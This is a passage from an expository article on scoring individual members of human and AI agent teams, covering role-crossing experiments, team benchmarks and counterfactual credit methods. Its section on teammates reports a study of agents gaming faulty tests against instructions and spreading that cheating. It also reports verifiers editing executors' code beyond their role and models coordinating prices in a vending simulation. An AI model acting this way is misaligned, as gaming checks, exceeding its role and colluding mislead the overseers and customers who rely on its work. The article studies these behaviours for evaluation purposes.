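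In 2015 PISA, the OECD's international test of fifteen-year-olds, measured collaborative problem solving by giving every pupil scripted computer teammates and having pupils choose their replies from lists of messages. Because all pupils had equivalent partners, the examiners could compare them without moving anyone between teams. However, the score describes only how a pupil works with those particular partners. A script cannot lose interest or take offence, and choosing a tactful message from a list is easier than writing one. The leadership experiment is some evidence that tests with computer partners can rank people much as tests with human partners do, but its computer followers could hold a conversation, unlike PISA's scripted teammates.

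### Crossing models with roles

Putting each member through 87 teams is impractical for students but not for AI agents. A developer can copy one model into every role and give every team the same tasks, so there is no need to draw lots. Suppose a developer has two models, M1 and M2, and needs a planner and a coder. These are the average scores of the four possible teams over many tasks:

| | M1 codes | M2 codes |
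|---|---|---|
| M1 plans | 60 | 70 |
| M2 plans | 50 | 60 |

The two teams that use only one model tie at 60, but the mixed teams show that the models differ by role. A team scores 10 points more with M1 as planner than with M2, whether the coder is M1 (60 against 50) or M2 (70 against 60). It also scores 10 points more with M2 as coder than with M1, whichever model plans. The developer should therefore let M1 plan and M2 code.

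The four scores can also be used to check the additive model. If each model adds a fixed amount in each role, the scores of the two one-model teams must have the same sum as the scores of the two mixed teams. Here they do, since 60 + 60 = 70 + 50.

If both mixed teams had scored 70, M1 and M2 would have the same average as planners (65) and as coders (65), so neither would be better at either job. The mixed teams would total 140 and the single-model teams 120, so the extra points would come from combining different models. Perhaps each corrects mistakes that the other misses. Giving either model credit for the extra points would be arbitrary.

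As with people in fixed jobs, the scores cannot show whether planning contributes more than coding. Running every possible team also becomes expensive as roles are added. Five roles and four models give 1,024 possible teams, but if the additive model holds, their scores depend on only 16 unknowns: one overall average, and three differences between models for each of the five roles. A developer can estimate these from 16 teams forming an orthogonal array, a set chosen so that, for any two roles, every combination of models appears exactly once. Sixteen scores are only enough to estimate the unknowns, so to test the additive model a developer would need to run extra teams and check whether the estimates predict their scores.

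### What happens with real models

Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, ran all 16 planner-and-executor pairs of four commercial models on five sets of tasks. (An executor carries out the plan, for example by using software tools.) They also tested smaller models, including two sizes of Qwen3.5. On questions about financial documents, these two answered the following percentages correctly:

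| | Small executor | Large executor |
|---|---|---|
| Small planner | 28.7 | 60.0 |
| Large planner | 20.0 | 57.3 |

A larger executor adds 31.3 points with the small planner and 37.3 with the large one, an average of 34.3. A larger planner lowers the score by 8.7 points with the small executor and 2.7 with the large one, an average change of −5.7. These averages are the Shapley values of the two upgrades, treated as team members, and they add up to the 28.6 points gained by upgrading both roles. The loss from the larger planner could be due to chance, but a developer who can afford only one upgrade should clearly choose the executor.

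The same decision would be wrong for tasks with medical records, where upgrading the planner added 29.0 points and upgrading the executor added only 3.0. In four of the five sets of tasks, the best model for a role was not the best model for the task overall, so choosing models from a single ranking would have produced worse teams.

Adding a role to a team can change which member is best at an existing one. In a test of general tool use, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues kept MiniMax-M2.7 as the executor and compared two planners. Teams completed 80.4% of tasks with GPT-5.4 as planner and 69.9% with GLM-5.1. The researchers then added GPT-5.4 as a verifier, which checks the plan before the executor starts. Teams still completed 80.4% with GPT-5.4 as planner, but 83.8% with GLM-5.1, a small advantage for GLM-5.1. GPT-5.4's 10.5-point lead as planner probably disappeared because the verifier could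 repair weak plans.

Models that score the same when they work with copies of themselves can also perform quite differently with other partners. In *GPTNT*, Parekh, McCallum and colleagues (2026) had five models play a two-player video game about defusing a bomb. Only the defuser can see the bomb, and only the expert has the instructions. All 25 pairings attempted 110 short missions, with the clock stopped while the models wrote their messages.

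Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 39.1% of the missions and two copies of GPT-5.2 in 38.2%. The following success rates show how the two models did as experts for each defuser:

| Defuser | Sonnet 4.6 as expert | GPT-5.2 as expert |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 39.1% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.4% | 38.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.3% | 13.6% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 10.9% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 16.4% | 12.7% |

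When Gemini was the defuser, Sonnet was a much better expert than GPT-5.2, with about 41 successful missions compared with 15. GPT-5.2 did at least as well as Sonnet only when the defuser was another copy of GPT-5.2. Tests that pair a model with itself are common and inexpensive, but they would have missed Sonnet's advantage with Gemini.

The table also shows that a good partner can't always make up for a weak one. InternVL never scored above 12.7% as defuser with any expert, including the three not shown. It often tried to click on parts of the screen that did not exist, and the expert could not correct this because it could not see the screen. Every expert would look bad if it were scored only with InternVL.

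Some pairs of models that seem to work especially well together were probably lucky. With Gemini as defuser, teams succeeded in 19.1% of missions when InternVL was the expert and 13.6% when GPT-5.2 was, although GPT-5.2 was the better expert on average. Parekh and colleagues suggest that some pairs may coordinate well, but they note that their sample is small. Chance could easily produce this difference, which is about 21 successful missions against 15.

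Luck was a bigger problem in *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tested all 27 ways of assigning three models to the roles of planner, executor and verifier, using 25 tasks. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different random seeds, the rank correlations between repetitions were only 0.09 to 0.28, so a team near the top in one repetition could easily be near the bottom in the next. They therefore averaged the results of the nine teams that had the same model in the same role. Anthropic's model led as executor by about 3 percentage points, but the three models performed too similarly as planners to rank. These averages can help a developer choose a model for one role, but the experiment could not reliably identify the best team.

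Testing each model in each role also assumes that agents keep to their roles. Kim and colleagues compared teams whose roles were only described in their instructions with teams whose roles were enforced by restricting access to files. Verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times without enforcement and 72 times with it, yet success rates hardly differed. Without enforced roles, a model could earn a high score as a verifier by doing the executor's programming.

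### Working with unfamiliar partners

Even with the same two models in the same task, the score can depend on which one speaks first. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) paired OpenAI's o3 with the weaker gpt-4.1-mini to solve mazes. The average score was 0.77 when o3 started the conversation and 0.62 when gpt-4.1-mini did. In one exchange that gpt-4.1-mini started, o3 partly copied its way of describing the maze, which was less precise than o3's usual one. The weaker model also picked up o3's conventions. A fair test of either model should therefore include both orders.

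Solo tests would reveal little of this. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) measured how far scores fall when two copies of a model have to solve a problem together that one could solve alone. Part of the fall might come from the extra reasoning needed to combine scattered information, so the researchers also gave the scattered information to a single agent. Across eleven models, the difficulty of coordinating accounted for 80% to 86% of the fall. Weidmann and Deming's first step, adjusting for solo skill, is therefore just as necessary for AI agents, because without it a developer cannot tell a model that works badly with others from one that cannot do the task.

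Some AI agents also adapt to what a partner can offer. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four models alone in a maze and then with human partners. The models that were reliable alone almost always acted for themselves when the human had no advantage, but involved the human in roughly 80% of their first decisions when the human had a shorter route. Command R, which was much weaker alone, did not adjust. Counting only how often each agent asked for help would have made an agent that rightly worked alone look like a poor teammate.

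Adapting to different partners is part of teamwork, so an agent's average result over many partners is meaningful even if its results vary between them. But the average depends on which partners the developer includes. An agent that works well with strong partners and badly with weak ones will rise or fall in the ranking as the mix changes. The developer should choose partners like those the agent will work with in use and report the worst results as well as the average.

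### When agents copy their teammates

Teammates can change whether an agent follows the rules, as well as how well it works. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could act honestly by submitting the correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

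When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, each agent could read a shared record of the code its teammates had submitted, labeled to show whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some of the extra cheating in teams came from the instructions rather than from teammates. In the first round, when the shared record was still empty, 33% of the agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the single agents who received this sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 out of 68 agents who had an empty team record and did not receive it. Developers who compare solo and team behaviour should therefore keep the instructions the same, to separate the effect of teammates from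 the effect of the wording.

Teammates still made a large difference when the wording was held constant. One accepted cheat in the record raised the rate of cheating from 44% to 96% in one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1, and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. Rejecting the cheat reduced the copying but did not stop it. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw one went on to cheat. Agents may copy an accepted cheat because it looks like permission, or because it shows them a method that works. The second explanation would also account for their copying rejected cheats.

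This behaviour could badly distort the results of an experiment that moves agents between teams. Suppose three agents work together, and the team's score is the number of them whose code passes the tests. If all three see only honest work, each has about a 4% chance of cheating, and the expected score is 3 × 0.04 = 0.12. Now suppose an agent that always cheats replaces one of them, and the other two see its accepted code. Each of those two then has about a 94% chance of cheating, and the expected score rises to 1 + 2 × 0.94 = 2.88. The score goes up whichever team the cheater joins, and most of the increase comes from its teammates' work, so Weidmann and Deming's method would rate it an outstanding team player.

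Removing the faulty test from the grader would fix this error, because the grader would no longer reward the cheat. But the other two agents would still behave differently depending on their teammates. An agent that is honest in one team and cheats in the next has no single rate of cheating for the developer to estimate. Honest teammates can also change behaviour. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. When one honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 12 cheated, and after a second warning, 2 did.

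An agent may also carry its behaviour from one team to the next. When agents kept their conversation but moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting each agent afresh therefore removes most of the carry-over, but it doesn't stop agents from influencing each other within a team.

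Agents also differ in how easily teammates influence them. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. A test with honest teammates would have been right about this model's tendency to cheat in this way, but badly wrong about gpt-4.1's. The developer would have had to put a cheater in the team to tell the two cases apart.

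## Simulated projects and companies run by software agents

Moving agents between teams takes many runs. Fewer are needed if each team consists of copies of one agent and the teams compete. The members still share one result, but since they are identical, the team's score is also a score for that kind of agent.

Okulewicz, Aniper and colleagues (2018), in *Bringing Together Project Simulation and Psychometric Tests*, tried this design in a business game called the Project Game. Their larger aim was for people and software agents to work on the same simulated projects, in a game that would measure the effect of each player's actions as well as the team's performance. In their view, existing business games focus on final results, and no product combined such a game with the players' personality test results.

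### The rules of the Project Game

*The Project Game* (Kaczmarski and Okulewicz, 2016) sets out the rules of a game for students who had to design its software. Two teams race to finish identical projects on a shared board. Pieces, which stand for a project's resources, appear at random in the middle of the board. Each team has its own goal area, where a few squares are goals, but the players don't know which ones. A player picks up a piece, carries it to the goal area and places it on a square. The player then learns either that the piece has completed a goal or that the square is not one.

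Some pieces are faulty, and placing one reveals nothing about the square, so the trip is wasted. A player can avoid this by testing the piece first. The project's level of risk is the probability that a piece is faulty.

Players see only part of the board and don't automatically learn what their teammates have found, so two of them may try the same square. They can prevent this by exchanging information. An exchange usually requires both players' consent, but the leader can exchange information with any teammate.

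In the experiment, each team had three players and four goals, on a board 6 squares wide and 18 long. Every action took time:

| Action | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Move one square | 20 |
| Pick up or place a piece | 20 |
| Look at the neighbouring squares | 100 |
| Test a piece | 200, later 50 |
| Exchange information | 300 |

These times largely determine which habits are worthwhile. On this board, a random square in the middle area is about 8 squares from a random square in a team's goal area. A wasted round trip therefore takes about 340 milliseconds (16 moves at 20 milliseconds each, plus 20 to place the piece). Testing takes 200 milliseconds for every piece and saves about 340 for every faulty one, so it saves time overall if more than about 59% of pieces are faulty (200/340). When a test takes only 50 milliseconds, the threshold falls to about 15%. These figures are rough because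 players go for the nearest piece, not a random one.

### Four strategies named after Belbin's team roles

Meredith Belbin's theory of team roles, which many companies use, describes nine ways in which people tend to behave in a team. It holds that a team's success depends on having a suitable mix of them. Okulewicz and colleagues programmed four strategies loosely based on these roles:

- The Shaper fetches the nearest piece and delivers it as fast as possible.
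- The Completer Finisher does the same but tests each piece before delivering it.
- The Teamworker doesn't test pieces, but exchanges information with a random teammate after finding out whether a square is a goal.
- The Monitor Evaluator both tests pieces and exchanges information.

The resemblance to Belbin's roles is slight. Belbin's Monitor Evaluator is a serious, critical person who decides slowly, and the Teamworker is a good listener who avoids conflict. The experiment is about testing and sharing information, and its four strategies cover every combination of the two.

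### Which strategies won

Teams of three identical agents played each other at four levels of risk. Okulewicz and colleagues give the win rates only as labels on a chart. This table matches the labels to strategies and risk levels in the way that best fits their description of the results. It shows how often the first team won:

| Match | 0% faulty | 20% faulty | 50% faulty | 80% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
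| Teamworkers against Shapers | 73% | 71% | 73% | 80% |
| Monitor Evaluators against Shapers | 50% | 59% | 64% | 72% |
| Monitor Evaluators against Teamworkers | 21% | 27% | 35% | 52% |
| Completer Finishers against Shapers, 50 ms test | 46% | 49% | 55% | 57% |
| Completer Finishers against Shapers, 200 ms test | 41% | 45% | 45% | 56% |

Sharing information helped most. Teamworkers beat Shapers at every level of risk, even though exchanging information takes almost as long as a wasted trip. One exchange can pass on everything a player has discovered, which may prevent several wasted trips.

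Testing became more useful as the risk rose. Okulewicz and colleagues conclude that testing alone beat the basic strategy only after they cut the time for a test from 200 to 50 milliseconds. In their table, however, Completer Finishers also won 56% of games with the 200-millisecond test when 80% of pieces were faulty. This fits the rough threshold of 59%, but it could be luck, because they report only that each pair of strategies played "several" games.

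The effect of testing also depended on whether the team shared information. When no pieces are faulty, testing wastes time. Teams that tested anyway won 41% of their games against otherwise identical teams when neither side shared information, but only 21% when both did. Perhaps teams that share information make fewer wasted trips, so testing takes up more of their total time. A researcher therefore can't add the same value for testing to a player's score in every team.

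### What uniform teams leave out

The experiment can compare strategies without breaking a tie, but it cannot measure one member's contribution to a mixed team. Replacing three Shapers with three Teamworkers raises the win rate against Shapers from 50% to about 73%. Most of that gain might come from the first Teamworker, who could pass information between the other two players, or it might appear only when all three share what they know. Testing mixed teams would be necessary to find out. If the three places in a team are interchangeable, four strategies can form 20 different teams, and the experiment covered only the four uniform ones.

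Counting the goals each player completes would not solve the problem. Suppose player A finds that a square is not a goal and spends 300 milliseconds telling player B, who tries the next square and completes a goal. The count would include B's goal but not A's message, which saved B a trip, and A would be left with a failed delivery. Role indicators for students also miss this kind of help.

An earlier simulation did use mixed teams. Okulewicz (2016), in *Finding an Optimal Team*, turned all nine Belbin roles into rules for finding the best value of a mathematical function, which stood for a project. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly changed the roles in teams of ten and favoured the teams that came closest to that value. Completer Finishers ended up as 45% of the leaders and 23% of the members, compared with the 11% expected by chance for each role. But the best leader depended on the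 project. Shapers led 52% of the teams for one function, and Teamworkers led 50% for another.

A role that often survives this process probably helps its teams, but the algorithm scored only whole teams, so a useless member could survive in a good team. Okulewicz also warned that some results might be due to oversimplified versions of the roles.

No people played in either study. Okulewicz and colleagues planned to build an interface for human players and compare their behaviour in the Project Game with their psychometric test results, but they do not appear to have published the interface or the comparison. So there is no evidence yet that people who score as Completer Finishers on a questionnaire would test more pieces than other players, or that the game can measure a person's contribution.

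A developer can form a team from copies of one AI agent, which a researcher cannot do with a person. But the team's results may not show how well the agent works with others, as in Parekh and colleagues' bomb-defusing experiment.

### Companies run by language models

Since 2025, developers have built business simulations for AI agents. Many put one agent in charge of a whole company, so there is no team result to divide. An early example is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine. In the newer version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs the business for a simulated year and deals with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. A model's score is the money it has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

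Even a company with one manager can have a second agent. *AutoVend* (2026), a paper about a later simulation, reports that the original Vending-Bench used a separate agent to carry out physical tasks. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not get products into the machine. It looked for emergency contacts, announced by email that the business had closed, and later complained about fees charged after the closure. The company's final balance includes the cost of this failure but does not show whether the manager or the other agent was responsible. This is less of a problem when comparing managers that all have the same helper.

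Futurism describes a newspaper's offices where two AI agents ran a real kiosk, one as operator and the other as chief executive. The business started with $1,000 and was ruined after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Here too, the loss alone does not show which agent was responsible.

In other tests, several agents compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes three models that each ran a vending machine on the same simulated street and could email each other under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Each model has its own result, as in a business game with one-person teams.

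But those balances depend on which rivals each model faced. The models began to coordinate their prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. If all three had kept to a high minimum, they might all have finished with more money without managing their businesses any better. A high balance can therefore partly reflect price-fixing, which a developer would not want to reward.

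*AutoVend* compares five agents with a simple program that controls stock by fixed rules. The agents manage a network of vending machines supplied from a shared warehouse, and every restocking requires a paid visit. Four of the five did worse than the program. Subtracting the program's result from a company's balance removes the money that almost any manager would have made. The difference is a leave-one-out score in which the program takes the absent manager's place.

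### Team projects with one score

Some newer tests require several agents to work on the same project. In *MAC-Bench*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first checked whether three popular tests for agent teams require teamwork. They examined 50 tasks from each. In two of the tests, 98% of the sampled tasks consisted of a single piece of work or of steps done mostly one after another. In the third, 74% did. A team could do well on most of these tasks without coordinating much.

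MAC-Bench has 48 business and software tasks. Each task typically has five substantial parts, some of which depend on each other. A program inspects the final files and records and calculates two scores. The progress score is the average share of each task's goals that the team achieved. The resolved rate is the share of tasks that the team completed in full without damaging anything it was supposed to leave alone. Both scores measure the whole team, and all agents in a team run on the same model.

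Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared four kinds of team with a single agent. The best team, Meta-Team, had a progress score of 22.6% with the model GPT-6 Luna, against 17.7% for the single agent. With DeepSeek-Flash, the scores were 23.9% and 21.9%. The other three teams did worse than the single agent, scoring between 5% and 10% with either model. Neither the single agent nor any team completed more than three of the 48 tasks. The researchers switched off extended reasoning. They also ran each task only once, so Meta-Team's 2-point lead with DeepSeek-Flash could easily be luck. The larger gaps suggest that three of the four ways of organising a team were not worth using on these tasks.

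MAC-Bench also gives examples of parts that look right separately but don't fit together. In a market task, one team's agents produced a consistent set of allocations and a consistent set of inspections, but 39 of the 48 inspections did not match the allocations they depended on.

In a software task, a planner's code relied on a component that the developer agent had not built. The developer could have built it, or the planner could have avoided relying on it. Blaming either agent requires a judgement about what each was supposed to do, and the failed result does not show that.

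### Milestones for each agent

One test that does give each agent its own score is described by Zhu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MultiAgentBench*. Its agents write research proposals, build structures in the video game Minecraft, diagnose database faults, write programs, bargain and play Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify the werewolves among them. Each task has a number of milestones, and an agent's score is the share of milestones it contributed to:

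$$\mathrm{KPI}_j = \frac{n_j}{M}.$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of milestones credited to agent $j$, and $M$ is the total number of milestones. KPI stands for "key performance indicator". The team's KPI is the average of its members' KPIs. If a task has four milestones and agent A contributes to all four, B to two and C to one, their KPIs are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the team's is about 0.58.

This breaks the tie, but a language model decides both whether the team has reached a milestone and which agents deserve credit for it. For research tasks, the model receives summaries of the previous and current rounds and the current results, not the full conversation. If a summary leaves out who first had an idea, the model may credit only the agent that wrote it up.

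The rule also gives every listed contributor full credit for a milestone. An agent that writes a whole proposal gets the same credit as one that improves a paragraph, as long as the model lists both. The rule does not account for whether the team would have reached the milestone without a particular agent, so it measures recorded involvement more than contribution as defined here.

Another problem is that the instructions for research tasks limit the model to naming the two or three main contributors when several agents helped. At most three agents can receive credit for a milestone, so the average KPI in a team of $N$ agents, where $N$ is at least 3, cannot exceed $3/N$. The maximum is 100% for three agents, 60% for five and 43% for seven. Zhu and colleagues found that the average KPI fell as they increased the team from one agent to seven, and they attributed this to the difficulty of collaborating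 in larger teams. But the limit on contributors could cause much of the fall, and the quality of the teams' work rose slightly.

Zhu and colleagues asked six people to check some of the language model's judgements in 60 games of Werewolf. The people rated only planning and communication, so this check provides no evidence about whether the right agents received credit for milestones. The paper also understates how much the people's ratings differed from the model's. It gives the largest difference between average communication scores as 0.38 on a five-point scale, but its figures for GPT-4o-mini, 3.61 from people and 3.00 from the model, differ by 0.61.

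A team can also score well for coordination while doing almost no useful work. In Minecraft, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest coordination score of the five models tested, 75 out of 100, but placed only 0.21% of the blocks correctly. Fewer than half of its commands could be carried out. A model that judges messages and plans may give high marks to a team that discusses a building well, even if the team builds hardly any of it.

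Werewolf can also be scored without a language model. In one version, the villagers receive 2 points if they vote out a werewolf and 2 if the witch, a villager with special powers, poisons one. Only the witch can use poison, so it is clear who acted. But the witch may have chosen the target because of what the seer, who can check players' identities, had revealed. To find out how much the seer's information helped, a developer would have to replay the night without it.

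## Experiments that rerun an AI team with a member removed or replaced

A developer can measure the effect of removing or replacing one member of an AI team by running a task many times from the same starting point, with and without the change, and taking the average difference in score. In Werewolf, for example, a developer can test how much the seer helped the witch by returning the game to the start of the night, removing the seer and letting the other agents play on. A teacher can't do this with students because they would remember the round.

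### Difference rewards and COMA

Computer scientists proposed this comparison before teams of language models existed. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999) defines an agent's "wonderful life utility" as, roughly, the team's score minus the score it would have had if the agent "had never existed". The name refers to the film *It's a Wonderful Life*.

Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, applied the idea to routers, the machines that pass packets of data through a network. Suppose two routers each have one packet to send, either over a shared link, which costs $x^3$ in total for $x$ packets, or over a private link, which costs 2 per packet. A router that minimises only its own packet's cost chooses the shared link, because one packet alone would cost 1 there. If both choose it, the total cost is 8. Removing one packet would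 reduce the total to 1, so each packet adds 7. On a private link it would add only 2, so a router penalised for what its packet adds to the total will switch. In Wolpert and Tumer's simulations, costs per packet were up to 32% higher when every router took the lowest-cost path for its own data than when the routers learned from rewards designed to serve the whole network.

Later researchers call this a difference reward. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, write it as

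$$D^a = r(s,\mathbf{u}) - r\bigl(s,(\mathbf{u}^{-a},c^a)\bigr).$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $\mathbf{u}$ is the list of everyone's actions, and $r$ is the team's reward. In the second term, agent $a$ takes a default action $c^a$, such as doing nothing, while the others act as before. So the formula compares the team's reward with the reward it would have received if $a$ had taken the default action. Any action that raises $D^a$ also raises the team's reward, because $a$'s choice does not affect the second term.

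Difference rewards require an extra simulation for each agent, and a good default action can be hard to choose. Foerster and colleagues' method, COMA, avoids both problems. It trains a "critic", a model that predicts the team's eventual reward $Q$, and gives agent $a$ the score

$$A^a = Q(s,\mathbf{u}) - \sum_{u'^a} \pi^a(u'^a\mid\tau^a)\,Q\bigl(s,(\mathbf{u}^{-a},u'^a)\bigr),$$

where $\pi^a(u'^a\mid\tau^a)$ is the probability that $a$ chooses action $u'^a$ after what it has seen so far. This compares the action $a$ took with the average of the actions it might have taken. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* had already described a score of this kind, the "aristocrat utility". Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on units fighting battles in the video game StarCraft, where it did significantly better on average than other methods of the same type.

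Suppose a team would earn 10 if a unit attacks, 6 if it waits and 2 if it retreats. The unit attacks. Its difference reward is 8 if the default is to retreat and 4 if the default is to wait. If the unit attacks 50% of the time, waits 30% and retreats 20%, the team's average reward is 7.2 and the unit's COMA score is 10 − 7.2 = 2.8.

COMA scores can't be used to rank the members of a team, because an agent's scores always average zero over its own choices. In the example, 0.5 × 2.8 − 0.3 × 1.2 − 0.2 × 5.2 = 0. An agent that makes the same excellent choice every time scores zero every time. The scores are useful for training an agent to repeat its better actions, but they don't measure how much the team gains from having that agent.

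### Removing an agent

The simplest way to rerun a team of language models is to leave one out. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) does this to train a pair of agents, a Thinker that analyses a problem and a Solver that answers it. The Solver also answers the problem without seeing the Thinker's text. The Thinker's credit is the pair's reward minus the reward for this solo answer, so the Thinker gets no credit for problems the Solver can solve alone.

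Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, compared several kinds of rerun on four sets of tasks: planning in Minecraft, office work, research questions and programming. The teams had four or five specialised agents, all running on GPT-5.4, and some also had an orchestrator. The researchers scored the agents on 100 tasks from each set, with three runs per task, then checked on 200 other tasks whether acting on the scores improved the team.

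Removing the agent with the worst score raised the success rate on the office tasks by 3.5 percentage points and cut token use by 26.5%, but on the research questions, removing even one agent lowered the success rate.

Redundancy also hid contributions in the office team. Two of its agents had the same job, handling customer records and email, and adding the second brought no further gain. Most agents on this team had leave-one-out scores near zero, and their rankings by leave-one-out score and by Shapley value correlated at only 0.10 to 0.50. Across all four sets of tasks, the correlation averaged between 0.66 and 0.82, depending on what the researchers changed about the agent. Part of that agreement came from teams with one indispensable agent, which both methods easily identify. When the researchers kept that agent in every team, the correlation for the remaining agents fell by 0.113 on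 average.

Lu and colleagues also tested asking an AI judge how the team would have done without a given agent. This used about a fifth as many tokens as actually removing the agent. But on the Minecraft tasks the judge was wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because it predicted success where the smaller team failed. A more capable judge did not reliably do better.

### Choosing a substitute

Removing some agents can break the team. Without the orchestrator to assign tasks, the other agents may produce nothing, so the orchestrator gets credit for the team's whole score. This shows that the team needs an agent to assign tasks, but not that this orchestrator does it well.

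If a developer instead gives the role to a substitute that is just as good, the score is zero, however important the role is.

Whether researchers remove or replace an agent can change which agents appear to matter. Lu and colleagues scored how evenly credit was spread among the agents, from 0 if one agent got all of it to 1 if every agent got the same amount. For Minecraft teams whose members communicated only through an orchestrator, the score was 0.58 when the researchers removed agents, with most of the credit going to indispensable roles. It was 0.93 when they instead replaced each agent's model with GPT-OSS-120B.

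Removing agents and replacing their models can lead to opposite decisions. Lu and colleagues studied a team of AI medical consultants that ran on GPT-5-mini, with Qwen 3.5 as the substitute. Replacing the model in three roles, including the specialist, raised the team's medical ethics score by 4 percentage points without lowering its diagnostic accuracy. When they instead removed three agents, chosen by their removal scores, the ethics score fell by 4.6 points. The team seems to have needed those roles filled, but not necessarily by the original model.

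It is therefore best to rerun the team with the change one is considering. Lu and colleagues tested this by looking for the agent whose instructions were most worth rewriting. The average success rate after the rewrite was 44.2% when they chose the agent by its Shapley value from removals, and 48.0% when they chose it by trying new instructions for one agent at a time. The second method also used 12% fewer tokens to find the agent.

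### Testing every combination

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, replaced several parts of an agent at once. They published a later version of the method, called ShapleyFlow, in *Attribution-Based Analysis and Optimization of Modular Agentic Workflows* (2026). ShapleyFlow divides an agent's work into four components: planning, reasoning, action and reflection on mistakes. Each component runs on either a weak baseline model, Llama 3 8B, or the model being tested, which gives $2^4 = 16$ combinations. The researchers tested nine models on more than 1,500 tasks, including shopping, mathematics and coordinating robots. The components belong to one agent, but the same method works for the members of a team.

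The 2026 paper gives all 16 scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 250 algebra problems. With Llama in every component, the agent solved 21.6% of the problems, and with Claude in every component it solved 84.4%. From the 16 scores, one can calculate what each component adds, in percentage points, when Claude takes it over first, when Claude takes it over last, and on average over all orders:

| Component | Upgraded first | Upgraded last | Shapley value |
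|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 37.2 | 42.8 | 39.8 |
| Reasoning | 16.4 | 19.6 | 17.7 |
| Reflection | 0.0 | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| Planning | −3.2 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Total | 50.4 | 73.2 | 62.8 |

The "upgraded last" column holds the leave-one-out scores, with Llama as the substitute. They add up to more than the 62.8 points that the full upgrade gained, because the components work better together. Yang, Huang and colleagues argue that this can make changing one component at a time misleading. But in this example the components rank in the same order in all three columns, and computing the leave-one-out scores takes only five combinations instead of 16.

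Upgrading only the planning gave 18.4%, which is lower than the 21.6% baseline, although the paper describes it as an improvement. The difference is eight problems out of 250, so it could easily be chance.

Yang, Huang and colleagues then gave each component the model with the highest Shapley value for it. These mixtures beat the best single model in four of the seven kinds of task and matched it in two. The mixture did worse in mathematics, scoring 83.8% against 86.6% for Qwen2.5-32B alone. A model's Shapley value for reasoning was measured in teams whose other components ran on the same model or on Llama, so it may not hold when the planner and the action component run on two other models.

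The researchers also repeated the robot tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the baseline and checked whether each pair of models stayed in the same order for each component. For reasoning, 92% of pairs kept their order, but for planning only 72% did, so the choice of baseline determined which model looked like the better planner in more than a quarter of pairs. All of these models are now old, but the check is worth repeating with newer ones.

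### Changing one message

Removing an agent affects everything it would have said. C3, the method that Chen and colleagues describe in *The Trace Is the State*, changes a single message:

1. Run the team once and keep the trace.
2. Go back to the point where an agent was about to write a message.
3. Have the same agent write several alternative messages.
4. Put each alternative into the trace and let the later agents finish the task several times.
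5. Give each alternative its average final score minus the average for the other alternatives.

Suppose a planner writes four alternative plans, and a coder tries to follow each plan four times. The coder succeeds 4, 3, 1 and 0 times, so the plans' average scores are 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Each plan's credit is its average score minus the average of the other three plans' scores. The other three plans average 0.33, so the first plan's credit is 0.67. The credits of the others are 0.33, −0.33 and −0.67.

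C3 works like COMA, except that it runs the alternatives instead of predicting their value. This suits language models, which have too many possible messages to list. Zhang's 2026 survey of training methods for agent teams includes no other method that tests individual messages this way.

Chen and colleagues compared C3 with a critic in a two-agent mathematics team, using 16 fresh continuations of each alternative as the reference. C3's ranking of the alternatives, based on four continuations each, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference, compared with 0.29 for the critic's ranking. Two separate sets of 16 continuations had a rank correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 did almost as well as possible.

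The method was much less reliable for the opening message in longer chains. Chen and colleagues divided each alternative message's four continuations into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives alike. The correlation was 0.64 in a chain of two agents, 0.15 in a chain of five and 0.01 in a chain of ten. In the longest chain, the first agent only restates the problem, so different versions of its message made little difference to the final answer. The noise also roughly doubled from the shortest chain to the longest, but the correlation fell mainly because the messages no longer differed much in their effects.

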